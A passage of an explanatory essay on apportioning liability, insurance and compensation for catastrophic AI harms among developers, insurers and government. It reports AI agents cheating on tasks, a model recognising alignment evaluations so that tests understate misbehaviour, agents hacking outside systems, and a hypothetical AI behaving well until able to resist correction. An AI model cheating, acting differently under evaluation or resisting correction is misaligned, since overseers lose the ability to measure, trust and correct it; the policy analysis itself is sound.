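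Revenue is a practical basis for dividing charges because accountants already audit it and a country can tax a foreign company's local sales. It also partly tracks use, and a model that nobody uses causes less harm. However, a company that puts AI into a search engine or an office suite can choose how much of the price to call AI revenue. The worst problem is that a company could publish a dangerous model for free and pay nothing.

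Basing charges on both compute and revenue would limit the damage from gaming either one. With equal weights, A would pay $4 billion, B $4.5 billion and C $1.5 billion. C would pay for its free model through the compute half, and hiding its training would save it only about half as much as it would if charges were based on compute alone.

Neither key does much to reward safety. The $50 million safety test described earlier saves a developer $100 million on average if the developer must pay the whole bill. If the accident were untraceable and the fund charged by revenue, A would save only $30 million and skip the test, while B would save $60 million and pay for it. Dividing the bill therefore creates moral hazard, because each developer's rivals pay part of the cost of its mistakes.

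One remedy is to let developers clear themselves, as the DES makers could. If A used its logs to prove that its model had played no part, B would owe $6 billion and C $4 billion under the compute key. This would give A and B a reason to keep complete records. But if C publishes its weights and has no logs, it cannot clear itself, and it would owe the full $10 billion once A and B had cleared themselves. That would be correct if the three companies were the only suspects, but unfair if the attackers had used a fourth company's model that nobody had considered. Limiting each company to its original share, as California did with DES, would protect C but leave $8 billion for someone else to pay.

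### Charging for measured behavior

A fund could instead charge developers according to how their models behave. *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), from the security startup Gray Swan, reports how often AI agents cheated on tasks across 25 scenarios, and the rates differed widely.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
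| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Suppose A, B and C had cheating rates of 0.8, 4.1 and 8.0 percent and customers used their models equally. Dividing the $10 billion in proportion to those rates would cost A $0.6 billion, B $3.2 billion and C $6.2 billion. If the fund multiplied each rate by the developer's share of revenue, to allow for differences in use, A would pay $0.7 billion, B $7.0 billion and C $2.3 billion.

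The rate has to apply to each model, because one company's models can differ widely. If 90 percent of a developer's customers used a model that cheated 8.0 percent of the time, and the rest used one that cheated 62.8 percent of the time, the developer's average rate would be 13.5 percent. Retiring the worse model would cut that average by about 40 percent. Charges based on compute or revenue don't give developers this incentive to retire it.

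When rates are low, a small error in measuring them can change the charge greatly. With equal use, if A's true rate were 1.6 percent instead of 0.8 percent, its bill would rise from $0.6 billion to $1.2 billion. A fund would need a very large number of test runs to measure that difference reliably, and the developers would dispute the runs.

Cheating is also only one kind of risk, since a model that never cheats may still follow a criminal's instructions. Gray Swan's figures might be a reasonable guide to which agents will break rules on their own, but a key for dividing charges for attacks by human criminals should depend more on how often a model refuses to help them.

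A bigger problem is that models often recognize tests. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, reported that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. This does not prove that the model behaved better because of it. But suppose a different model cheats 8 percent of the time when it thinks a task is real and 1 percent when it suspects a test. If it suspects 96 percent of the tests, its measured rate is

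0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 8% ≈ 1.3%

The developer would pay for less than one-sixth of its model's real rate. Basing billions of dollars in charges on the tests would also encourage developers to train for them, and some might produce models that are better at recognizing tests but behave no better. Inspectors could reduce the problem by checking a sample of real agents' work, but they would need access to customers' data.

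One advantage of measured behavior over the other keys is that anyone can download and test an open-weight model, even if its developer is abroad and refuses to cooperate. But the test covers only the version the developer published, and a criminal may have removed the model's safeguards.

### When either of two firms could have caused the harm

Courts normally ask whether a harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. This test works badly when two companies can do the same thing at about the same time, as recently happened in cryptography. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies announced on December 5 that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found them while testing unreleased models, told the US government first and are withholding their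 methods. They say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public.

Now suppose that A and B had each made such a discovery, both methods leaked on the same day, and thieves used them to steal $10 billion. Each company could truthfully say that the thieves would have succeeded with the other's method alone. Neither company meets the but-for test, so a court that applied it strictly would hold neither liable.

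Courts have mostly rejected this outcome. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a railroad's fire merged with another fire before reaching the plaintiff's property. The Minnesota Supreme Court held that the railroad was liable if its fire was a material factor in the damage, even if the other fire would have burned the property anyway. Under that approach, both A and B would be liable for the theft.

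The question is harder if only A's method leaks, and B would have found and leaked the same method three months later. A caused the theft, and a court would probably make it pay. But A could argue that it only brought forward a loss that was coming anyway. That argument fails if banks would have replaced the weak cryptography within those three months, because A's leak then caused the full $10 billion loss. It is stronger if banks would have been just as exposed three months later, since the leak then made much less difference. Anthropic and OpenAI have both moved their own switch to newer standards up to the first half of 2027, so even a few months could matter a lot.

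The but-for test can also produce charges that total more than the loss. If the thieves needed A's model to find a flaw and B's model to exploit it, each company would count as a cause of the whole $10 billion loss, and their bills would add up to $20 billion.

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint result into shares that always add up to the total. The method uses every order in which the companies could arrive one at a time. In each order, the company whose arrival first makes the attack possible bears the whole loss. Each company's charge is the average of what it bears across all the orders.

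Suppose either A's or B's model could find the flaw an attack needs, but only C could supply the agent to exploit it. The three developers can arrive in six orders. C completes the attack in the four orders where A or B arrives before it. In the other two, C comes first and the next developer to arrive completes the attack, so A and B complete it once each. C therefore pays four-sixths of the $10 billion, or $6.67 billion, and A and B pay $1.67 billion each. The but-for test would charge C the entire $10 billion.

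This result seems sensible, since A and B were replaceable and C was not. But the method requires knowing what every combination of models could have done. An investigator who cannot identify the model is unlikely to know that, so the method would probably be more useful for settling disputes among companies that have admitted involvement.

### The model strict liability bill

The main detailed proposal for dividing catastrophic AI liability is the model state bill that the Future of Life Institute published in July 2026. The thresholds described earlier, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, determine when it applies. According to its text, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, it would work as follows:

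- A frontier developer is strictly liable for catastrophic harm that its model causes. It cannot escape by arguing that the model acted on its own.
- Liability is joint and several across the chain of development. This includes the frontier developer of the original model and any other frontier developers that substantially modified the model or released its weights. It excludes very remote contributors.
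- A developer that pays can seek contribution from the others. Judges consider how much each one added to the model's capabilities and to the way it was deployed, and how closely its actions were connected to the harm.
- A developer that releases weights is liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from the model, or from any model derived from it, for five years after the release.
- Businesses that use a model, cloud companies, universities and end users are exempt from this liability, though other laws still apply to them.

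The Future of Life Institute favors strict liability partly because developers hold any evidence of their own carelessness. It also complains that developers use contracts to push liability onto customers who cannot test or fix the models. The bill would void contracts that make anyone else cover a frontier developer's liability.

Joint and several liability would help victims when one model has several developers. If C built a dangerous model on top of B's published weights, victims could collect all $10 billion from B, and B would have to pursue C for its share. A would owe nothing because it did not help develop the model. The bill therefore does not solve the problem for victims who know only that the model came from A, B or C, since they cannot say which developers are liable. They would have to rely on older rules such as the one for the two hunters.

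The thresholds add to this difficulty. The bill totals deaths over 12 months separately for each developer's models. If AI agents from three developers caused 150 deaths in separate accidents, 50 per developer, none of the developers would reach the threshold. If the accidents couldn't be traced to particular developers, nobody could tell whether any of them had reached it.

The bill also leaves out some developers who could contribute to a disaster. A developer counts as a frontier developer only if it has run a training process of more than 10²⁶ computational operations. A small group that strips the safeguards from B's model would use far less computation, so B would be liable for the resulting disaster and could not seek contribution from the group under the bill. B might sue the group under another law, but the group would probably have little money.

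This is part of the argument that the bill would discourage open models. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea*, lists harm to open-source AI among the main downsides of strict liability. Suppose a released model has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing a $10 billion disaster. Over five years, its developer would face an expected cost of about $50 million. A company that sells access can raise prices to cover this cost, watch for misuse and shut the model down, but one that gives the model away earns little from it directly and can't recall it.

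Supporters can reply that the $50 million is a real cost, which the victims will bear if the developer does not. This argument is persuasive for a model that adds a lot to what criminals can do. It is less so for a model whose benefits go mostly to researchers and small businesses, because the developer would pay for all the catastrophic harm but receive few of the benefits. A legislature might reasonably subsidize the insurance for useful open models with modest risks.

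Foreign releases weaken the case for the bill further. If an American company withholds its weights and criminals download a similar foreign model instead, the bill will have prevented little harm and removed a defendant who could pay damages. The five-year limit is also arbitrary. It would be too short for a flaw that an attacker plants now and exploits in six years, but longer than many models stay in wide use.

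Kahn's other objections are that strict liability might not work at all and might push AI companies into their customers' markets. A developer that has to pay for its customers' accidents has more reason to build the final product itself, so that it can control the risk. Strict liability would also give a judgment-proof developer only a weak incentive. The bill requires neither insurance nor a fund, so victims of a $100 billion disaster would know whom to sue but might find that no one could pay them.

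### Federal bills

Congress has considered several liability bills without passing one. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* describes it as creating a federal right to bring product liability claims over harm from AI.

The AI LEAD Act would address some orphan shares. A deployer (a business that puts an AI system to use) could ask to leave a lawsuit if the developer was available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. If the developer had disappeared, the deployer would stay in the case and might have to pay. Foreign developers could not deploy their systems in the United States without naming an American agent to receive court papers,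 according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section*. This would make it easier to sue a foreign company that sells online access, but it would do much less about model weights that Americans had already downloaded.

Interest grew in the autumn of 2026, after developers disclosed that their agents had hacked outside systems. Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make AI developers and operators civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Hawley's plan covered reckless design by developers and reckless deployment by users (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). At a hearing on September 30, most of his fellow Republicans on the subcommittee stressed competition with China instead. The law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt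 strict liability and noted that criminal hacking laws may require proof of intent, a standard meant for human defendants.

A week later, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and plan AI bills that may clarify when companies are responsible for harm. They had not yet named a specific bill, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

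Some federal proposals would also restrict the states. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that senators discussed a draft in September that combined a duty of care for developers with a provision to override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, such a law could stop a state from adopting the Future of Life Institute's bill or an AI superfund.

A court cannot apply a recklessness standard like Hawley's when the model is unknown, because it cannot judge the design. Strict liability removes the need to judge the design, but the court would still need to know whose model caused the harm. To cover untraceable harm, Congress would have to choose a formula for dividing the charges among developers and decide who pays the orphan shares.

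## Harms that compensation cannot repair

Even if Congress chose a formula and every developer paid its share on time, the payments might not restore what the victims had lost, and the prospect of paying might not have made any developer more careful.

### Compensation and deterrence

Damages are supposed to make victims whole and to discourage harm. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil explains that making a victim whole means paying her enough that, in theory, she would not mind whether she had both the injury and the money or neither. Damages discourage harm because a developer that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it.

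Money can compensate a victim or deter future accidents without doing both. A victim's own insurance can fully cover her losses without costing the responsible party anything, while a fine paid to the Treasury may deter the next accident but leaves her no better off.

When a company causes more damage than it can pay for, both aims suffer. Friedman calls the two failures underdeterrence and undercompensation.

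### Four kinds of loss

How much a payment can do depends on what is lost and on who is left afterwards.

- **Repairable damage.** Money buys back roughly what the victim had. If an AI agent deletes a company's records, the developer can pay to rebuild them and make up for the lost sales.
- **Permanent loss.** Somebody can pay, but the payment does not undo the harm. A family can receive damages for a death, and evacuees from Fukushima received money but did not get their old communities back.
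- **Loss beyond anyone's means.** Victims and courts survive, but no company, insurer or government can pay in full.
- **Loss with no way to settle it.** There is no claimant, no payer, no working court, or no money that still buys anything.

One event can cause several kinds of loss. An attack on a power grid might kill hospital patients and also destroy transformers, which engineers can replace. These kinds are separate from the three sizes of loss used so far. A single death, for example, is permanent even though it is an ordinary loss by size.

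In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) uses "practically non-compensable" for losses too large to insure, human extinction, and the collapse of the legal system. Separating the first from the other two is useful because a larger reserve can help victims of an enormous loss as long as someone survives to pay them. Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in scenarios where compensation would not be feasible. That claim depends on how likely the worst scenarios are, which nobody can measure.

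Even a disaster smaller than the word "catastrophe" might suggest can cause losses that no one could pay. Weil believes the largest insurance policies cover around $10 billion. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million when they weigh the cost of safety rules, so a $10 billion policy would cover about 1,000 deaths. A million deaths would be valued at $10 trillion.

### Why a company ignores harm it cannot pay for

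Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how limited wealth affects a company's choices. Let x be what the company spends on precaution, p(x) the chance of an accident, H the harm it would do and W the company's wealth. Society is best off if the company chooses the x that minimizes

x + p(x)·H

Under strict liability, the company cannot lose more than it has, so it minimizes

x + p(x)·min(H, W)

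Suppose a company worth $500 billion could take an $8 billion precaution that would cut the chance of a $10 trillion harm from 2 percent to 1 percent.

| $ billion | Society | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the precaution | 200 | 10 |
| Expected loss with it | 100 | 5 |
| Saving | 100 | 5 |
| Cost of the precaution | 8 | 8 |
| Net gain | +92 | −3 |

The company declines the precaution, even though it would save society more than 12 times its cost. The company would recoup that cost only if it were worth at least $800 billion. If the accident happened, victims would recover at most 5% of their losses.

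The company's limited wealth also affects whether it releases the model. If releasing it without the precaution would earn $15 billion, the company would go ahead, because its own expected loss is only $10 billion. But even with the precaution, release costs society $108 billion on average. Society would be better off without the model unless its total value to everyone is at least that much.

The company also has little reason to buy insurance. A fair premium for full cover would be 2 percent of $10 trillion, or $200 billion, and $190 billion of that would pay for damages the company could not pay itself. Shavell found that compulsory insurance can correct a company's incentives if insurers can see how careful it is, but can make it less careful if they can't. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds that such requirements may undesirably keep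 out some firms with few assets. In this example, requiring full cover would keep out every firm, because nobody sells $10 trillion of cover.

Shavell's comparison of liability rules poses a problem for strict liability. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes the care the law requires owes nothing. If the law required the $8 billion precaution, the company would take it to avoid an expected loss of $10 billion. In this example, any company worth between $400 billion and $800 billion would take the precaution under negligence but not under strict liability.

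Negligence liability works only if courts can tell which precautions were worth taking and victims can prove that the company skipped one. Both are difficult with a new technology. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) defends negligence as the main basis for AI liability, but warns that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. A developer that doesn't look for flaws leaves less evidence that it ignored them. The paper concludes that liability after the fact is inadequate, and that government bodies or neutral experts need to check developers' work beforehand.

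*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites strong evidence from environmental law that judgment-proof companies take too little care, which supports Shavell's theory. It also describes an opposing effect. Precautions are slightly cheaper for a company that might go bankrupt, because victims would otherwise have collected the money spent on them after an accident. In the example, this would be worth 1 percent of $8 billion, or $80 million, which is far too little to change the decision.

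The same article finds little sign of traditional judgment-proofness at the major AI developers. This is plausible for many catastrophes as the article defines them, which are rare, sudden losses above $100 million. A company worth $500 billion could pay for a $10 billion accident, so it has a strong financial reason to prevent one. Its incentives would fail only if the losses were much larger, or if it expected a government rescue and so acted as though it had less to lose.

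### When a larger fund does not help

If money could repair a loss but no one could pay for all of it, a larger fund helps victims. A reserve of $1 trillion would pay 10 cents on the dollar for a $10 trillion loss, and a $2 trillion reserve would pay 20 cents. Neither would make a developer more careful unless the levy that finances the fund rose with the risk the developer took, because the developer has already paid the levy and will not get it back if the accident never happens.

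A disaster may also greatly reduce the value of a fund's reserve. Funds mostly hold claims on other people's money. A government bond is repaid with money from future taxpayers or lenders, and a share is a right to part of a company's profits. If the disaster damages the economy, these claims lose value just when victims need the money.

If a disaster halved the market value of a fund holding $1 trillion in shares and bonds, and doubled the price of building work and medical care, the fund could buy only as much of these services as $250 billion would have bought the day before. Spending the money faster would not quickly add builders or nurses. Most of the extra spending would affect who received help from those still working.

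A fund's foreign investments would help a country through a disaster that stayed within its borders, but not through a worldwide one. Stores of vaccines, food and spare transformers would remain useful even if money did not. A fund that kept such stores would be valuable, but it would be closer to a civil defense agency than to a compensation scheme.

Deterrence breaks down for a related reason. Let q be the chance that, after the accident, someone can still make the company pay. Its expected penalty is then

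p(x)·q·min(H, W)

The precaution in the example saves the company $5 billion when q is 1, $500 million when q is 0.1, and nothing when q is zero, even if the company is rich enough to cover the whole loss. Spreading liability among several companies does not change this. As Weil wrote in an online discussion, joint and several liability does little good if "no one is alive to sue or be sued".

A government backstop has the same limit. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, calls this an "extreme judgment-proof problem" and points out that governments are judgment-proof against existential risks too. A government normally has a financial reason to make a dangerous industry carry insurance, because it will probably have to help the victims if the industry can't. It has no such reason to prepare for an existential disaster, because it would not be paying anyone afterward.

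Weil proposes adding punitive damages when a smaller accident could easily have become an uncompensable one. The developer would then pay for the larger risk while courts could still collect the money. In a post for LawAI, a legal research institute, he acknowledges that this works poorly for risks that are unlikely to produce warning shots. For example, if an AI system behaved well until it was strong enough to resist correction, there might be no smaller accident to sue over.

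### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

When money cannot repair a harm, decisions made beforehand matter more. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) observed that every loss is irreversible in the sense that time runs in only one direction. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets that afternoon back. The term "irreversible" needs a narrower meaning to be useful, and he offered two.

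In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to preserve a redwood forest or let loggers clear it. Preserving the forest lets officials change their minds later, which they cannot do once it is cleared. While they are unsure what the forest is worth, keeping it therefore has an additional benefit, called option value. Fisher later gave three conditions for option value: future costs and benefits are uncertain, people can expect to learn more, and at least one of the choices is irreversible.

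Publishing an AI model's weights meets the last condition, because the developer cannot recall the copies. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of being safe. Publishing it would bring $10 billion in benefits if it is safe and do $60 billion of harm if it is dangerous. Waiting a year would reduce the benefits by $1 billion, but testing during that year would show for certain whether the model was safe, and the developer would publish it only if it was.

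publish now: 0.9 × $10 billion − 0.1 × $60 billion = $3 billion

wait a year: 0.9 × $9 billion = $8.1 billion

Publication today would pass a simple cost-benefit analysis, because its value of $3 billion is above zero. But waiting is worth $5.1 billion more, and it is still better if the tests catch more than 15 percent of dangerous models. If they catch none, the delay costs $900 million on average.

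By the same arithmetic, publishing immediately would be better if a year's delay cost more than about $6.7 billion, perhaps because the model would speed up the search for new medicines. Deaths among patients waiting for those medicines would be irreversible too. Sunstein raises a similar difficulty for climate policy. Governments and companies cannot recover what they spend on cutting emissions, and replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power brings irreversible risks of its own.

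He also considers the argument that future generations will probably be richer and know more, so they may be better able to solve some problems. The argument is reasonable for a harm that grows slowly and leaves people able to respond, but it is a weak reason to postpone precautions against an event that might leave future generations much poorer or prevent them from existing.

Sunstein's other meaning of irreversibility comes from environmental ethics, where a loss is irreversible if nothing else can replace what is gone. People who want to save a species will spend only a limited amount on it, but they do not think the same sum would replace it. A fund that has paid every claim in full may therefore still leave a serious loss behind, although this does not tell a legislature how much to spend on prevention. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, adds that outsiders may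 never know whether an attempt to repair a loss was enough.

If money would not be an adequate remedy for such a loss, a judge can issue an injunction, which is an order to stop, before the loss occurs. In 1987 the US Supreme Court said that environmental harm "can seldom be adequately remedied by money damages" and that judges should usually grant an injunction when such harm is likely, though it refused to presume that all environmental harm is irreparable.

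A requirement that harm be "likely" would be hard to meet in an AI case. A 1 percent chance of a $10 trillion loss has an expected cost of $100 billion, but a judge could reasonably find the loss unlikely. Regulators may have more freedom to act on such a risk. Sunstein (2006) argued in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* that the mere possibility of a catastrophe can justify extra safeguards against the worst outcomes.

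Whoever makes the decision should probably make it early. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, argued in a case about a federal project that officials are reluctant to tear down what they have built. An AI system would similarly be much harder to withdraw once hospitals and banks depended on it.

### How far compensation still reaches

Courts and compensation funds have long compensated families for deaths that money cannot undo, and rightly so. A payment can replace a parent's income or cover a child's education. Having to pay can also deter companies from causing harm, because their incentive to take care depends on how much they must pay, even if the money makes no one whole.

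Damages deter well only if they are high enough. In the AXRP interview, Weil says that damages for a death tend to be lower than the figures regulators use, largely because courts do not count what life was worth to the person who lost it. If a court would award $4 million for a death that regulators value at $10 million, a developer would refuse a $6 million precaution that was certain to prevent the death. A legislature could fix that by raising awards, which would strengthen deterrence for accidents that kill a few people or a few hundred but would add no deterrence once a company already owed more than it had.

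Another reply is that a developer's owners and staff would also suffer in a catastrophe. Weil agrees, but says their loss is not as bad as killing eight billion people and ending all future civilization. He wants the law to make developers take that larger loss into account. If the $8 billion precaution cut the chance of human extinction from 2 percent to 1 percent, it would save 80 million lives on average, at $100 each. A founder who owned a tenth of the company would bear $800 million of the cost. If he cared only about himself, he would have to value his own life at $80 billion to approve the precaution.

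Most founders presumably care about their families, and many about strangers, but they may still take a risk if they think a rival will take it anyway. Friedman quotes Elon Musk, who said he had been dragging his feet on AI and humanoid robots until he realized that "it's happening whether I do it or not". Managers also tend to stay in their jobs for only a few years and answer to investors who watch quarterly earnings, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes, so they may give rare disasters too little attention.

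Shareholders with broad investments have a better financial reason to want the precaution. A pension fund that owns 1 percent of every listed company would pay $80 million toward it through its share of the developer. If a tenth of the $100 billion in avoided harm would have fallen on companies in its portfolio, the pension fund would save $100 million. This incentive could deter a developer from causing disaster-sized losses, provided that such investors understand the risk and have enough votes to act on it.

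The most hopeful reply is that many of the AI disasters people fear would leave courts and governments functioning. The COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States about $16 trillion by the estimate Friedman uses, yet the Treasury kept borrowing and judges kept hearing cases. No developer could pay for the damage from an AI-enabled pandemic or cyberattack on that scale, but victims could still sue, and the government could still compensate some of them. The threat of losing the whole company would still deter a developer's owners, though only up to the company's value.

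Studies of nuclear war suggest that societies might recover from even worse disasters. Hirshleifer (1965), in *Economic Recovery*, expected a period of hardship after a nuclear attack but thought the historical record did not justify pessimism about eventual recovery. *The Effects of Nuclear War* estimated that even a few million survivors could sustain a reasonably modern economy under favorable circumstances. In its account, recovery would depend on whether enough people and resources survived and whether the survivors could organize themselves.

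However, recovering over several decades is a much lower standard than having courts that can collect a debt the following year. The survivors might rebuild an economy without ever tracing the company responsible or honoring its old debts. After a lasting loss of human control over AI systems, many people might survive and courts might still order payment, but those orders would mean little if nobody could enforce them against the systems that controlled the money.

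## Sharing AI losses among developers, insurers and government

An AI disaster that left courts and governments working could still cost far more than any one company could pay. Several proposals would divide such a loss into layers, with each payer taking over when the previous one runs out of money. The developer and its insurer would pay first, then other developers and outside investors, and finally the government. The proposals are mostly compatible, although nobody designed them as a set.

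### One company to sue, with insurance behind it

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, based the bottom layer on nuclear law. He proposed special rules for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law might define them by the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, the threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as a power grid). The developer of the frontier model would have strict, exclusive liability up to a cap, much like a nuclear operator, and would have to carry insurance for it. Because liability would be exclusive, victims could not sue the business that used the model or the cloud company that ran it. The developer could still argue that a claimant had wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit it.

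Exclusive liability lets insurers offer a larger policy with the same money. If one accident could lead to claims against a developer, a cloud company and a hospital, each with a $1 billion policy, insurers have to be ready to pay $3 billion. If victims could claim only from the developer, insurers could use that money to back a single $3 billion policy. Trout and colleagues note that such rules typically restrict only whom victims may sue, so the developer could still try to recover money from a hospital that misused its model.

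Trout chooses the developer, arguing that it can usually prevent accidents most cheaply, especially as models become more autonomous and their users understand them less. This is persuasive when an agent breaks into a bank on its own, but less so when a company connects a model to a chemical plant without any safeguards, because that company could easily have prevented the accident.

He argues that premiums would be prohibitive without the cap, and that a cap much above $200 billion would reduce developers' activity without making them more careful. He would set the cap well above what a developer could pay, so that it wouldn't reduce what victims receive. That works for a startup, but not for the richest developers. His later article, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, put the stock market values of Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon in the trillions. A $200 billion cap would protect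 them from damages they might well be able to pay.

Compulsory insurance does not require a cap on liability. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) proposes leaving developers fully liable and making them insure part of that liability. He presents this as an alternative to bills that let developers choose and pay their own safety auditors, who have a reason to be lenient if they depend on repeat business. An insurer that underestimates the risk has to pay the claims. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent, but would not have to judge which models were safe.

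Weil accepts that this works only up to the amount an insurer can pay. Beyond that the insurer is judgment-proof too, so its premiums will hardly reflect the risk of extreme catastrophes. He therefore wants insurers to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones, and he wants public oversight of the risks that premiums leave out.

Trout adds a reason for making insurance compulsory even for rich companies. The developers that grow fastest may be the ones that most underestimate the danger. A compulsory premium turns an uncertain future cost into a definite bill this year, which developers have to pay even if they think the risk is small.

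### What insurers would sell

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* estimates that no company has assembled more than about $20 billion of cover across all its property and casualty policies. Little of that would be available for AI at first. Trout's conversations with insurers suggested that a few might sell several hundred million dollars of catastrophic cover at an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit, compared with 0.05 to 0.5 percent for a typical cyber policy. He expects that nobody would sell cover much above $500 million.

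He nevertheless recommends requiring each of the few frontier developers to carry at least $2 billion of insurance for named catastrophic risks, which insurers could not exclude. The government would encourage developers to supply this cover by forming a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If they didn't, it would make insurers form a joint underwriting association, a pool in which they share a risk that none of them wants to take alone. At an annual premium of 10 percent, $2 billion of cover would cost each developer $200 million a year.

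Trout contrasts this with a mandate that would cover many companies and small accidents, with limits of about $100 million. Insurers would compete for that business and mostly wait to see what goes wrong. The largest developers would satisfy the mandate with captives, which are insurance companies they own.

A captive may only appear to transfer the risk. Suppose a developer pays its captive $200 million a year for three years and then faces a $2 billion claim. The captive has $600 million, so the parent must pay the other $1.4 billion. If the disaster has bankrupted the parent, victims get only the captive's $600 million. A subsidiary is also unlikely to tell its parent to delay a product, which is the main thing Trout wants an insurer to do. He would bar developers from using their own captives to meet the requirement and accept only insurers with high financial-strength ratings.

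### Would insurers make developers more careful?

Some insurers have made their customers safer. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist give the example of a fire insurance mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752. The mutual encouraged people to build in brick and improved firefighters' equipment.

Cyber insurance is a more recent and less encouraging precedent. According to CSIS's summary of a 2025 study by law professor Daniel Schwarcz and cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff, insurers competed on price and breadth of coverage, required little security from policyholders and enforced their requirements inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably helped finance the criminals.

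In the podcast interview *Managing AI Risks*, Wolff (2026) separates the AI risks that insurance could reduce from those it probably could not. Self-driving cars are a promising case because there will be many accidents, owners will report nearly all of them, and everyone will know that a computer was driving. Insurers could learn from the claims and require better software, much as they once did with seat belts. Rare catastrophic failures do not generate enough data for this, and it is not always clear how much AI contributed to an attack.

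Cyber insurers did price their risks successfully. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that they paid out only 32.4 percent of their premiums in claims in 2017, the year of the large WannaCry and NotPetya attacks. This shows that premiums were high enough, but not that customers became harder to hack, since an insurer can do well by charging careless customers enough to cover their losses.

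The article has a better answer in its account of when insurance reduces harm. Buying insurance gives a company less reason to take care. The insurer can offset this by inspecting the company, refusing cover to the most reckless and charging more for greater risk. Harm falls only if these efforts outweigh the loss of care, which depends on two things:

1. How bad the company's incentives were to begin with. Frontier developers are racing for customers, have overconfident founders and underinvest in safety research that rivals can copy. There is therefore a lot for an insurer to improve.
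2. Whether the insurer has the means and motive to improve them. A cyber insurer that pays to make a customer safer may lose that customer to a cheaper competitor. A specialist with a few large customers and no competitors keeps more of the benefit.

American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adjusts premiums based on what the engineers find. Frontier AI has few developers, so a dedicated insurer could resemble American Nuclear Insurers more than the cyber insurance market. But AI models change faster than reactors, and most of the people who understand frontier models work for the developers.

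Insurance pricing can help even if it is imprecise. An insurer that cannot tell careful developers from careless ones can still charge each developer by the size of its business, which discourages developers from deploying risky products too widely. The insurer can also refuse to cover developers that lack particular safeguards, as some cyber insurers do with companies that don't use multi-factor authentication.

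The article predicts much worse results from hazard funds. It argues that a national fund with a flat levy, such as the one for oil spills, creates the worst moral hazard and does nothing to improve safety, so it makes sense only alongside strict regulation. This is right about the levy but too harsh on the oil regime as a whole, because the polluter pays first and can lose its liability cap through misconduct. An AI fund would need similar liability rules beneath it.

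### Making other developers pay the rest

Friedman proposes shared residual liability. If one frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, all the others would have to cover the rest. He modeled this on state guaranty associations, through which surviving insurers pay a failed insurer's customers.

The other developers would pay only after a court had found the first developer liable. Friedman would divide the bill according to riskiness, using a formula based on inputs such as compute, model size and revenue, though any such formula has its difficulties.

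Friedman's scheme is meant to give developers a reason to watch each other. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 2 percent chance of causing $150 billion of damage, and a precaution would cut the chance to 1 percent. Under ordinary strict liability, the precaution saves the developer $1 billion on average, because the developer cannot lose more than it has. Under Friedman's scheme, the precaution also saves rival developers $500 million on average, because they would owe the other $50 billion.

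If the precaution costs $1.3 billion, D will not buy it alone. But if its rivals contributed $400 million, D would pay only $900 million, and all of them would be better off. Friedman expects developers to make agreements like this, covering shared safety tools, common standards and outside audits. He suggests an antitrust exemption to ensure these agreements are legal. The exemption would have to be narrow, because rivals that meet to discuss safety could also agree to raise prices.

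The bargain requires D's rivals to know that the precaution exists and that D has not taken it. Developers guard their methods closely, so rivals are unlikely to know this unless an outside body can inspect every developer.

Sharing costs could also make D less careful. Friedman's main answer is that the others should pay nothing until D has run out of money. D then loses as much as it would under ordinary liability, so its incentive to take care is no weaker. If the others instead paid for losses above a fixed $20 billion, the precaution would save D only $200 million.

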